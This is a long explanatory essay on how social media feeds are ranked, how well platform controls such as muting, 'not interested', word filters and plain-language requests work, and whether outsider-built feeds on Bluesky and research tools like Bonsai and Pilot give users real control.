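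Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues don't see their result as a case against moderation, because they measured what happened to readers, and toxic posts also hurt the people they target. They cite evidence that less hateful content online can mean fewer hate crimes. They suggest labeling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, and treating posts from friends more leniently than posts from influencers and institutions.

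### A platform populated by language models

Neither experiment could change what everyone else on the platform was posting, but a simulation can if its users behave enough like people. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a small platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a persona drawn from an American election survey. The simulated users could post about the news, repost, and follow one another. Each saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular ones from accounts they didn't.

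The users sorted themselves by party, and about a tenth of them collected at least three quarters of all the followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11. The researchers then tried six changes, each in an extreme form:

- A chronological order for strangers' posts spread attention much more evenly, but strengthened the link between extreme views and influence.
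- Promoting posts that showed empathy and reasoning weakened that link. It also raised the share of follows that crossed group lines from about 8% to 13%, and concentrated attention on fewer posts.
- Playing down the most reposted posts spread attention somewhat more evenly and changed little else.
- Boosting posts from the other party, hiding follower counts and hiding biographies made little difference to any of these problems.

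Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problem may come more from the design of social networks than from ranking. People repost what provokes them, reposts bring followers, and followers determine whose posts get seen next.

The results support that conclusion less firmly than the paper suggests. The paper says these problems arose without any recommendation algorithm, yet half of every user's feed was strangers' posts chosen for their popularity, which is a crude form of engagement-based ranking. The new ranking rules also applied only to that half. The problem the changes were meant to fix was slight, with a correlation of 0.11 that was only 0.01 in one of the five runs. The simulation tracked followers and reposts, not how users felt about the other party, so it doesn't contradict the Ranking Challenge.

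Larooij and Törnberg warn that language models are black boxes with their own biases, so a model asked to play a Republican may play a stereotype, and that simulations like theirs are hard to check against reality. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), by a team that includes Meta employees, compared a simulation with people. Adding news to the feeds of 13,835 simulated users changed their behaviour in the same direction as in a comparable human study. Moving news up the feed had a larger effect in the simulation, but the team hadn't checked that result against people. For now, simulations are better for choosing which interventions to test than for ruling any out.

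### Whose idea of a good post?

A ranker that places compassion above outrage applies someone's idea of good conversation to every user's feed. This can harm people with a just complaint. A bridging feed in Alabama in 1960, for example, would have favoured posts that both segregationists and their opponents liked, and buried most of what the civil rights movement had to say.

Defenders of these rankers usually reply that engagement-based ranking isn't neutral either. X chose to give a predicted reply the same weight as ten likes, and a chronological feed favours whoever posts most. Somebody has to choose an order, and a company that chooses to rank by engagement is responsible for the results.

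That reply is correct, but it shows only that engagement-based ranking needs a defence too, not that compassion or approval from both parties is the right replacement. Engagement-based ranking also has the advantage of responding to what each user does, while a toxicity penalty applies to people whether they want it or not. Survey answers are the best of these options because they also respond to the user, provided that the company hasn't tried several questions and kept the one that gave the answer it wanted.

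It also matters whom a change is supposed to benefit. Add News reduced polarisation but made people's experience slightly worse, so a platform couldn't honestly defend it as giving users what they want. It would have to argue that calmer politics benefits everyone, as a town might defend a noise limit by citing the benefit to neighbours. That can be a good argument, but residents can vote out a council that sets the limit too low, while users have no vote at Meta. Stray and colleagues say they aim to make conflict constructive without eliminating it, but somebody still has to decide which conflicts count as constructive.

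A platform could reduce the problem by publishing the weight of each such term, as X does for replies, and letting people set it to zero or choose their own value. But the people who most enjoy insulting the other side would probably be the first to switch the penalty off, and their targets would have no say in it.

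## The controls platforms give their users

The large platforms don't let users edit the weight of a predicted reply, but they offer plenty of other settings. The doctoral student Cameron Moy found nine common kinds on the five platforms most popular with American teenagers, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*. A long menu doesn't amount to user control, which is the ability to change what a feed shows, deliberately and with a lasting effect. A setting gives people that ability only if it passes four tests:

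1. The user knows it exists.
2. The user can say what they mean with it.
3. The user sees the feed change.
4. The change lasts.

Suppose Marek has given up gambling and wants betting tips out of his feed. He may never find the right setting. If he presses "not interested" on a tipster's video, the platform can't tell whether he objects to gambling, to football or to that tipster. The tips may keep coming, or stop for a week and then return.

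### Follow, mute and block

Following accounts used to be the main way to shape a feed. In a June 2026 essay reprinted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram head Adam Mosseri wrote that this tool "quietly stopped working". The main feed on every major app now consists mostly of posts from accounts people never chose to follow. According to Mosseri, YouTube made the switch in 2016, Instagram gradually from 2020, and X and Threads (Meta's rival to X) in 2023. Even if Marek unfollows every tipster he knows, the ranker can still recommend others.

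Muting and blocking do much better on the four tests, because most people understand them, they work immediately and they last until the user reverses them. According to *User Control*, Meta's list of its settings, muting hides an account's posts while the user still follows it, and blocking also stops the other person from sending messages. But each removes only one account at a time, and there are thousands of tipsters.

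### "Not interested"

Facebook added "Show more" and "Show less" buttons in October 2022 and later renamed them "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). The buttons are easy to use, but users can express very little with them. In October 2026 Facebook began asking some people follow-up questions after they press one, so a user might now be able to explain that they like football but not betting.

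The effect of pressing a button may also be short-lived. When Meta brought the buttons to Reels, its short videos, it said "Show less" would "temporarily" lower the ranking score of that reel and similar ones, Social Media Today reported. Someone who wants to stop seeing a subject permanently would have to keep pressing the button.

On X, the ranker predicts how likely a user is to press the button on a post and lowers the post's score accordingly. If Marek's presses raised that prediction for betting posts from 0.1% to 2%, each of those posts would lose about 0.82 points under the August 2026 weights, more than it would gain if he were certain to like it. Outsiders can't check how much one press changes the prediction.

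### Filters for words, subjects and AI

Word filters are imprecise but reliable. X removes posts that contain muted words before ranking begins, so users can't bring them back by lingering on similar posts. Meta's filter hides suggested posts with chosen words in their captions or hashtags, and the company gives the example of a vegetarian filtering out "steak". In 2025 TikTok began adding related words automatically, so a filter for "remodeling" also covers "renovation", according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article.

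Filtering out a word is an imprecise way to filter out a subject, though. If Marek filters out "odds", he may lose a post about the odds of rain and still get a tipster's video captioned "Big weekend!" He also can't easily tell when the filter hides a post by mistake, since he never sees the posts it hides.

TikTok's "Manage Topics" has sliders for broad subjects such as sport, travel and current affairs. The sport slider doesn't help someone who wants to see matches but not betting. TikTok says that its topic controls don't eliminate a subject. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, thinks platforms should make this limit clear wherever people set the controls. Meta lets users choose whether it recommends political posts, and it counts posts on some social issues as political.

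Filters for AI-made posts are newer. Pinterest introduced one in October 2025 for subjects such as beauty and home decor, and TikTok announced a slider for AI-made videos in November. Facebook instead treated AI-made reels like any others that autumn and pointed people who disliked what they saw to the "Not Interested" option, according to ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels*.

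A platform can filter out only the AI-made posts it recognises. In Science Feedback's audit of six platforms, 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation had a visible label, so a filter that relied on those labels would have missed about five out of six of those posts. Detection software could catch some of the rest. Even a filter that caught every AI-made post might remove some that people want, since many people who are sick of mass-produced videos would be happy to keep a history teacher's AI-animated lesson.

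### The chronological tab and the reset

Users can understand exactly what a chronological tab does, which is its one great advantage over every other control. It would remove strangers' betting tips from Marek's feed, as long as the tab shows only accounts he follows. But it changes the whole feed to remove one subject, and he would lose the ranking that helps him find his sister's posts among hundreds of others.

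A chronological feed tab may not give users lasting control. When Instagram brought back a chronological feed in 2022, users couldn't make it the default and had to select it each time they opened the app.

A reset clears the interests that a platform has inferred from someone's behaviour. Instagram announced one in November 2024, and TikTok has one too. A reset suits someone who wants a fresh start, but it deletes Marek's inferred interest in woodworking along with the one in betting. The platform then starts learning again from what he does. Trattner points out that someone who removes one inferred interest may expect it to stay removed, which a general reset doesn't guarantee.

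### Asking in plain words

Platforms now let people describe what they want to see. Mosseri explains in his essay that large language models made this possible. Ranking systems represent each post as a set of numbers, like coordinates on a map, with similar posts close together. People can't interpret these numbers, but a large language model can describe a cluster of posts as, for example, "men's fashion". A company can then show users a readable list of their supposed interests and let them correct it.

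Threads was early to let people type requests for what their feeds show. It launched "Dear Algo" in February 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. A user writes a public post that starts with "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. The request changes the user's feed for three days, and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026).

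Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said the feed should ideally change within minutes of a request's approval. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that posts shown because of a request carry a note explaining why. These notes are a good way to show that a request for more of something has worked, but a request for less is harder to confirm because there is no post to attach a note to.

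To use Dear Algo, Marek would have had to post publicly on Threads that he wanted fewer betting posts. In June 2026 Threads added "Your Algo", which keeps requests private and lets people set them to last one, three or seven days. The seven-day maximum is long enough for someone avoiding spoilers about a television series but too short for someone giving up gambling.

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lists the topics Instagram predicts users like and lets them add or remove some. They can tap a topic to see examples of the videos it covers, as Social Media Today noted when the tool reached all American users of Reels in December 2025. By June 2026 the tool also applied to Instagram's main feed and Explore page.

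Facebook's tool has the same name. On 13 October 2026 the company added a chatbot prompt, so people can type what they want instead of only editing a list. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, reports that it covers the main feed and Reels, and that the company says the system responds immediately. A month later Meta's engineers explained that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. Facebook combines these instructions with the signals it already had, so a typed request is one of many influences on the feed.

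YouTube has tested a similar prompt called "Your Custom Feed". TikTok still relies mainly on its sliders and word filters. X has muted words, a "not interested" button and a tab for followed accounts, and in 2025 Musk promised that people would also be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok.

People can say what they mean much more easily by typing. They can type "football, but no betting" in five seconds, but cannot express it with any set of sliders. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving social media for democratic discourse*, propose tools of this kind so that feeds reflect people's conscious goals as well as their habits. Whether existing tools achieve that depends on how much they change the feed and for how long.

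### Whether the buttons work

The best-known test of feedback buttons is a 2022 study of YouTube by the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet. A browser extension gave 22,722 volunteers a button for rejecting a video. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to groups, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or nothing. They then counted how many later recommendations resembled the rejected videos.

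| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removing the video from the watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Someone who used "not interested" still saw 89 of every 100 unwanted videos they would otherwise have seen. YouTube replied that its controls don't filter out whole topics or viewpoints, because doing so could create echo chambers. That policy is reasonable for some subjects, but filtering out betting tips seems unlikely to put Marek in an echo chamber.

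Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They built automated accounts that watched many videos on one subject until it took up more of the homepage, and then had each account try to get rid of the subject by a single method. Repeatedly pressing "not interested" on homepage recommendations worked best, removing on average 88% of the recommendations on the subject. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions beside a playing video.

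YouTube may have improved the button between the two studies, but I think the difference between people and bots explains more of the difference in results. The bots pressed the button repeatedly on one subject and did nothing to contradict it. Mozilla's volunteers were ordinary users who rejected a video and then kept watching whatever they liked. The button seems able to change a homepage if someone uses it as persistently as the bots did, but few people do.

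### Who uses controls, and who only feels in control

Many people don't know these controls exist. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube, and 44% had never heard of the "not interested" button. Of those who knew about it, 83% had used it, which is a little under half of the whole sample. If those figures are typical, most people who have never used the button don't know it exists.

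Instagram has apparently seen the same problem. In June 2026 Mosseri said the company was working on making Your Algorithm "feel more present". Two ideas were to let people open it by dragging down the home screen and to put it between reels (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*). Companies seldom publish how many people use their controls, but Meta (2022) acknowledged that its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons gave its models fewer data points to learn from than likes and other interactions, which produced billions of examples.

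People who find a control may like it even if it doesn't work. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) gave people an experimental feed with settings that either worked or behaved randomly. Participants were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

A company could therefore give users a slider that does nothing and truthfully report that they were happier. So the test of seeing the feed change has to require a measured change in the feed, not just a user's impression of one. The placebo result also makes me wary of surveys in which people praise the new tools.

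No outsider appears to have published measurements of how the plain-language tools (Dear Algo, Your Algo and both versions of Your Algorithm) change a feed, and Facebook's typed version is less than two months old. There is little evidence on TikTok's sliders either. Moy, whose review included TikTok and YouTube, concluded that there is "little understanding" of how the controls change feeds.

Comparing one account's feed before and after a request wouldn't show whether the control works, because the feed might have changed anyway. Suppose betting posts make up 10% of Marek's feed and he asks for fewer just before the World Cup. A week later they make up 12%, and he decides the tool is useless. If an identical account that made no request had gone from 10% to 20%, his request would have cut the share of betting posts by 40%.

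Researchers could run such pairs with AI agents like those Morosini, Cen and colleagues used to audit X. Both agents in a pair would follow the same accounts and linger on the same kinds of post, but only one would ask to see less of a subject. Trattner adds that the tests should continue over time to see whether an excluded subject returns before the agreed date.

### When someone asks for less and then lingers

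Trattner, who studies news recommenders, gives the example of someone whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. The person reads everything they can find about it for two weeks. The test results are reassuring, but the illness keeps turning up in the person's feed because their reading showed an interest in it.

Users can now tell a platform to stop showing them videos about an illness, but if they later pause on another one, the pause is hard to interpret. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and Trattner notes that platforms can't reliably distinguish these reasons from watch time alone.

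If a platform treats a "show less" instruction as just one signal among many, the user's later behaviour can gradually cancel it out. Suppose the instruction halves the score of every betting post, and each week in which Marek lingers on one raises his predicted engagement with the rest by 20%. After four weeks the predictions have roughly doubled (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), so betting posts score about as high as they did before his instruction, and nobody has told him that it has stopped working.

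Other rules are possible, and each suits some people better than others. A rule that suits Marek may not suit Priya, who asked for less baseball, then happened to watch a playoff game and loved it.

| Rule | Marek lingers on a betting post | Priya lingers on a baseball post |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour counts as usual | Betting returns | Baseball returns, as she now wants |
| The instruction wins for a week | Betting returns after a week | She misses a few days of baseball |
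| The instruction wins until the user changes it | Betting stays away | She misses baseball until she remembers the setting |
| The platform asks whether the user has changed their mind | He has to refuse again, perhaps at a weak moment | She gets baseball back with one tap |

Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, so reading one related article shouldn't end it. He also wants platforms to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to explain what they will show instead. A softer "show less" could still adapt to behaviour if people know it will.

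I think he is right about removals, mainly because one possible mistake can do much more harm than the other. Priya can search for baseball if a platform wrongly keeps it from her, but Marek may lose his rent if it wrongly brings betting back. The best objection is that people forget their settings, so a filter someone set in a bad month could still be shaping their feed two years later. A yearly reminder listing the instructions in force would solve most of that problem, and it would tempt Marek less than a question that appears just after he has paused on a betting tip.

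When a user asks to see less of something, a platform could use the request to set how many such posts appear and the user's behaviour to choose which ones. If someone asks for less politics, for example, the platform could limit political posts to one in twenty and select them based on what the person reads. The limit would not change even if the person lingered on political posts.

Threads currently treats requests to see more of a subject and requests to see less of it unequally, perhaps unintentionally. Hayes said that if people engage a lot with the posts they asked for, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing them such posts. A request for more can therefore have a permanent effect. Someone who asks for less sees few posts on the subject, and so has little chance to show the ranker that they don't want them. When the request expires after seven days, the ranker may still have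 their old profile.

Instructions also need limits on what they cover. Trattner gives the example of a reader who wants to keep following a local newspaper but see fewer unsolicited disaster videos. Pausing those videos shouldn't unfollow the newspaper or hide its coverage from search. A platform will sometimes misunderstand such a request, so it should show the user how it interpreted the request and let them correct it.

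### Why companies offer controls

Companies present these tools as a service to users. Frantz (2015) introduced a set of controls for Facebook's feed in *Updated Controls for News Feed*, writing that "you're the only one who truly knows what is most meaningful to you." Eleven years later, Mosseri wrote that the industry hadn't properly reckoned with what recommendations did to people's sense of control, and that people are uneasy about social media partly because they feel the experience is happening to them.

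He also says that letting people shape Instagram is "in our best interest as a business." TechCrunch's article more bluntly describes the tools as a way for the companies to boost engagement. There is some evidence that asking people what they want helps the business. Facebook surveyed Reels users on how well videos matched their interests, and using the answers in ranking improved retention, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

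The instructions may also be valuable as data. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's conversations with its AI features to personalise posts and advertisements, as Meta (2025) announced. If that includes what people type into Your Algorithm, a request for more posts about a first pregnancy also gives the company's advertising system information it might have taken weeks to infer. However, the evidence that Meta uses feed controls for advertising is weak. An engineering post on advertising by Meta (2026) mentions "Not interested" feedback, but attributes improvements in ads to the interests Meta infers from engagement.

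Neither motive makes a control bad. A company can offer a control to increase use of its app and still give people a better feed. The motives conflict only when a control would make people use the app less, and Meta's record on such controls is mixed. It lets people stop all suggested posts in their feed, which probably reduces viewing time somewhat, but only for 30 days at a time.

Meta's "Daily Time Limit" only reminds users that they have reached their limit. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people chose limits they couldn't override on the spot, and their use fell by 16%. A company willing to put users' requests ahead of its own interests could add a version that locks the app until morning. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studies feed design, reports that platforms often tie employees' performance targets closely to engagement, so an employee who proposed that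 lock might get a smaller bonus if the company adopted it.

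## Feeds and filters built by outsiders

An outside developer loses no bonus when people spend less time on Instagram. That is part of the appeal of middleware, which is software from a third party that selects, orders or filters posts between a platform and its users. The word covers three designs, which need very different things from the platform:

| Design | What the outsider does | Example | What the platform has to provide |
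|---|---|---|---|
| Outside feed | Chooses the posts and their order | Custom feeds on Bluesky | Access to public posts and a place to show the feed |
| Add-on filter | Labels or hides posts in the platform's own feed | A service that labels AI-made images | A way to attach labels or hide posts |
| On-device reranker | Reorders the page in the user's browser | The extension that Piccardi and colleagues tested on X | Nothing, as long as the company doesn't block it |

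The team behind the X extension has released its code so that others can write their own rankers, according to Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature*.

### The case for middleware

The best-known proposal came from a working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, which began meeting at Stanford in January 2020. It assumes that a few companies have too much power over what people see, that competition could spread that power, and that users would choose among the competitors.

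The Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet's *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* describes the platforms as having economic, social and political influence that very few private entities had ever had. Fukuyama and two colleagues compared this influence to a loaded weapon on a table, which the people sitting there now probably won't pick up but someone with worse intentions could (Democracy Digest, *How to save democracy from technology*). In *The Future of Platform Power*, published the year before Elon Musk bought Twitter, Fukuyama (2021) asked those who trusted platforms to protect democracy how they would feel if a media tycoon controlled Twitter.

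Fukuyama (2021), in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, begins the case for competition by rejecting four other remedies as inadequate: breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data, and privacy law. A broken-up Facebook might regrow, because people join the network their friends are on. American free-speech law rules out much content regulation. Limits on collecting data could protect the companies that already hold the most. Middleware would leave the network whole and let outsiders compete only over which posts users see.

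Users might then pick a feed from a civil rights group, a fact-checking organisation or a company that caters to families. The argument holds only if many users do so, because a platform loses little power if nearly everyone keeps its default feed.

Several critics objected that middleware wouldn't reduce hate speech and conspiracy theories and might spread them further. Fukuyama replied that neither governments nor companies could legitimately suppress such speech, and that he wanted to curb the platforms' power to amplify or silence it. By that standard, middleware could succeed even if some people chose hateful feeds, but the standard doesn't suit someone who mainly wants less hostility online.

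By July 2021 he had also come to think that only a light version of the idea was politically feasible, such as credibility labels added to what the platform shows, with the platforms still removing pornography and graphic violence. This gives up much of the original argument, because a label can warn people about a post but can't bring back one that the platform has deleted or ranked too low for anyone to see.

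### How a custom feed reaches the screen

Bluesky went well beyond labels in 2023, when it began letting anyone supply a whole feed. Suppose someone runs a feed about growing vegetables:

1. Their server reads Bluesky's public stream of new posts and keeps those that match a rule, such as containing the word "tomato".
2. A user opens the feed, and the app asks Bluesky's server for it.
3. Bluesky's server looks up who runs the feed and asks that person's server for posts. It also passes on who is asking, in case the feed is personalised.
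4. The feed's server returns an ordered list of post addresses, without any text or pictures, and a marker for where the next page starts.
5. Bluesky's server fetches the posts themselves, applies the user's blocks and moderation settings, and sends the result to the app.

The outsider chooses which posts appear and in what order, without storing everyone's photos. Bluesky still handles the request at both ends, so it decides how easily people can find the feed and whether the app shows it.

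### Who builds the feeds

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 people who build Bluesky feeds and two who make tools for building them. In January 2026 they also collected data on 88,302 custom feeds by nearly 42,000 creators.

Most of the feeds are simple. Of the 24 creators, 21 used a ready-made tool such as SkyFeed or Graze, usually to match keywords or hashtags. Some got a filter working without fully understanding it and avoided changing it afterwards. Other feeds go beyond keywords. One accepts posts only from a vetted list of news organisations, and another lets any reader add a post by replying to it with a particular word.

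Some creators leave their feed alone after setting it up, while others keep managing it, welcoming newcomers and removing spammers. One had sent thousands of messages inviting fans of a game to join, and admitted that they couldn't keep this up. In about two thirds of feeds, none of the latest 500 posts came from the feed's creator. Feeds whose creators did post had a median of 12 interactions per post, compared with fewer than 2 for the rest. It's unclear whether the creators' participation caused the difference, since creators may also be more likely to keep posting in feeds that are already active.

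Hardly anyone makes money from building these feeds and filters. The creator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated earning $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from advertisements, which made up about 2% of the feed's posts, and gave away roughly half of the money. The developer of a tool that hosts thousands of feeds had about 150 sponsors and had once received a $1,000 grant from Bluesky. After the surge of new users around the 2024 US election, donations no longer covered the cost of the servers. If a hobbyist stops running a tool like this, thousands of other people's feeds could go offline.

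Reach is very uneven. About 44% of the feeds had no likes. Among the others, the median was 3 likes, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Likes are a rough measure of reach because Bluesky doesn't publish how many people open a feed. One creator said his server had to handle a million people at once during major events.

Bluesky's own Discover feed has an advantage over outsiders' feeds because it can learn from clicks and views, although the company has recently begun sharing detailed data with people who build feeds. Feed creators also complained that newcomers don't learn that custom feeds exist, and that Bluesky's list of suggestions shows the same popular feeds as two years ago.

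As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, "For You", a personalised feed built by an independent developer, became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Fukuyama could count that as a success, since an outsider had won users in open competition. It is less encouraging for anyone who hoped that free choice would lead people away from personalised ranking.

### One request, step by step

Keyword rules can't express much of what people want from a feed. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that builds a Bluesky feed from a description in ordinary words. A user could type "less outrage, more local news", for example.

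**Planning.** An AI model turns a user's sentence into suggested sources and rules, which the user can edit. It might suggest local newspapers' accounts as sources, with rules that local news is "strongly preferred" and outrage is "shown less often".

**Sourcing.** The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back four days, and then looks for new ones every half hour.

To curate the feed, the model scores each post from 0 to 10. Posts Rosa strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts she wants to see less often get 1 or 2, and posts she never wants to see get 0. Only posts that score 0 disappear from the feed.

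**Ranking.** The software ranks the remaining posts by relevance, by recency and by popularity, then combines the three rankings. Rosa chooses how much each ranking counts by picking a preset such as "Focused" or "Trending".

The last step, weighting the orderings, can undo the others. Suppose a feed has two posts, a report on Akron's budget that ranks higher on relevance and an insult aimed at a senator that ranks higher on recency and popularity. In each ordering, the higher post gets 2 points and the lower one gets 1. If relevance counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the report scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.6, the insult scores 1.4, and the report goes first. If popularity counts for 60% and the other two for 20% each, the insult goes first, by 1.8 to 1.2. Rosa asked for less outrage, but if she picks the preset that favors popularity, the insult appears at the top of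 her feed.

A furious post about the closure of an Akron school is harder to score. It deserves at least an 8 as local news but a 1 or 2 as outrage, and the model has to give it a single number. Rosa may not have decided which score she would want.

Bonsai also has no data on where posts or accounts come from, so it can identify local news only by its source or wording. One participant in the trial asked to see more people from the area, found the resulting feed overwhelming, and built one about print magazines instead.

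Fifteen Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and made 36 feeds. Annotators checked posts from 14 of these feeds against the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and said 7% should have been excluded. Participants discovered accounts they wouldn't otherwise have found. One was relieved that liking a post didn't make the feed show more like it.

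The feeds took more work than people were used to. Four participants put a lot of effort into theirs and thought it worthwhile, and five were content with roughly the first version. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either stopped using Bonsai or started again. The study shows what such a tool makes possible, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much better the tool is than Bluesky's own feeds.

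### Asking the next question

An interviewer could have asked Rosa whether an angry post about her local school counts as outrage. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of interview with 400 people. Each participant first described the feed they wanted. Half then answered an AI interviewer's questions about the feed's purpose, topics, and the tone and quality of its posts. The others wrote a second description after reading instructions that covered similar points. The software built a feed from each description, and participants compared their two feeds without being told which was which.

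One participant wanted to know what was happening "in my community". The interviewer asked which city or region that meant, and the participant said northeast Ohio. The first feed had contained irrelevant weather alerts, while the second had more local items and less politics.

| How participants made the second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
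| AI interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People liked 56% of the posts in the feeds from the interviews, up from 50% in their first feeds, and disliked 22%, down from 28%. The gain was modest, but the written instructions on what to think about produced no clear gain, so interviewing people seems to help more.

The interview could also make a feed too narrow. Some people found theirs repetitive, and a handful got an empty feed. One participant who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer after adding other preferences, because the software searched only 10,000 to 20,000 posts and few met every condition. The study lasted a single session, so novelty may account for some of the satisfaction.

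### Pointing at the part that matters

In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) put the controls next to the posts. In the fullest version of their Bluesky tool, Rosa could click the topic "schools" on the furious post and ask for more of it without also asking for more furious posts. She could also type requests, and an AI model would propose rules for her to accept or reject. A fixed formula would then apply the rules she accepted.

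Seven people tried an early version for about an hour, and all of them felt they had more control than on their usual platforms. Ten people then compared three later versions, from simple preference buttons to the full set of tools. When one participant filtered out a dietary term by keyword, the feed emptied. Matching the term by meaning brought the useful posts back. Four of the ten found a version with fewer controls more demanding, mainly because its mistakes were harder to correct. But the number who said the controls interfered with reading rose from one with the simplest version to three with the next and five with the full set.

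None of the versions let people describe the feed as a whole. Six participants wanted more variety or balance, and one wanted the software to ignore their instructions about 10% of the time. A rule applied to one post at a time can't ensure variety, because whether a post adds variety depends on the posts around it.

Users can also tell a feed what they want by setting sliders for basic human values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, an AI model scores each post on X from 0 to 6 for each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition and power. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and the software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. If Rosa sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and the other values to 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3.

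The researchers tested whether people could tell the re-sorted feed from X's own ranking. In the first experiment, 141 participants saw the two feeds side by side and identified the one sorted by a value they held strongly 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised their feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider, but about 62% of the time if they had moved more. The experiments didn't measure whether people were happier with their re-sorted feeds.

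### Friends' data, computing costs and missing posts

An outside company would have to read Rosa's friends' posts to rank her Facebook feed. She can agree to that for herself but not for them. People have reason to worry, because a quiz app installed by about 270,000 people let the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtain data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Fukuyama said he didn't see how middleware could work among friends without everyone's permission, but he thought the problem was smaller on Twitter, where most posts are public.

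A program on Rosa's own device could avoid the problem by reading her friends' posts without sending them anywhere, but only if the AI model also runs on the device. The extension that Piccardi and colleagues used sent posts to an outside model.

Popowski and colleagues warn that someone could build a feed that gathers public posts by vulnerable people and directs harassers to them. Someone with 40 followers may post publicly without expecting thousands of readers.

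Cost and speed are also obstacles. The interview system used GPT-5 throughout and took several minutes to rate the posts for one feed. El Malki and colleagues don't expect any large platform to adopt Bonsai's design as it stands. Much of the expense comes from judging every post again for every user. If 1,000 people each want 10,000 posts judged, the model has to make 10 million judgements. Goyal and colleagues instead have a model tag each post with its topics, then apply each user's rules with ordinary software. If the 1,000 users shared the same 10,000 posts, the model would have to process only those 10,000. Tags are cruder than separate judgements for each user, and probably wouldn't distinguish an angry post about a school from a contemptuous one. Fukuyama's group thought regulators would have to make platforms share some of their advertising revenue to pay for outside services.

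A reranker is also limited to the posts the platform sends. The values experiments drew on up to about 270 posts from each person's "For You" feed and showed the top 20. An extension can fetch more posts before sorting them, or insert material from elsewhere, as one ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did with news. An outside feed on Bluesky doesn't depend on the platform's selection, but it can't show local news that nobody has posted.

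### Whether people will switch

Evidence from Bluesky and YouTube counts against the premise that users will choose feeds built by outsiders. Bluesky was built around that choice and attracts people who like the idea, yet most of its custom feeds have a handful of likes or none. Many YouTube users don't know about the "not interested" button, which takes far less effort to use than finding another feed.

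Defenders can reply that few people need to build anything. Rosa could subscribe to a feed that a local newspaper maintains. A platform could also offer several feeds when people sign up instead of leaving them to search. Outside feeds might have some influence even if few people use them, because a company that knows its users can leave has a reason to treat them better.

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who opens an outside feed on Bluesky is still on Bluesky, and the company may not lose much when they switch. The other two replies are more promising, but both depend on the platform to make outside feeds easy to find. El Malki and colleagues also warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company cites controls that few people use to justify changing nothing else.

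So far, middleware has helped a motivated minority, and people with unusual needs may value it a great deal. It hasn't yet produced the shift in power that Fukuyama had in mind.

### Shutting out the other side

Some participants in the Bonsai trial worried about building themselves an echo chamber. One said that ordinary feeds create echo chambers too, but that it "feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Popowski and colleagues say people might avoid the news altogether or settle into feeds full of misinformation. The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from Twitter users' answers is consistent with the concern about echo chambers, since it showed people fewer posts from their political opponents.

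It matters whether people ask for "no insults" or "no Republicans." A keyword filter handles both requests badly, but a tool that can interpret ordinary language could hide insults without hiding Republicans. Requests for variety in the PILOT study suggest that many people also want to be surprised, and one Bonsai user was pleased to get articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow. But the participants were small groups of volunteers, mostly from universities, and people who dislike the other party more may ask for something else.

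The 2020 experiment with like-minded content on Facebook suggests that a narrower feed may not harden anyone's views. One can also object in principle to forcing opposing views on adults who have declined them, since nobody makes newspaper readers buy a second paper. A tool could still warn people about what they are missing, for example by notifying Rosa that her outrage rule hid 30 posts about the school closure last week.

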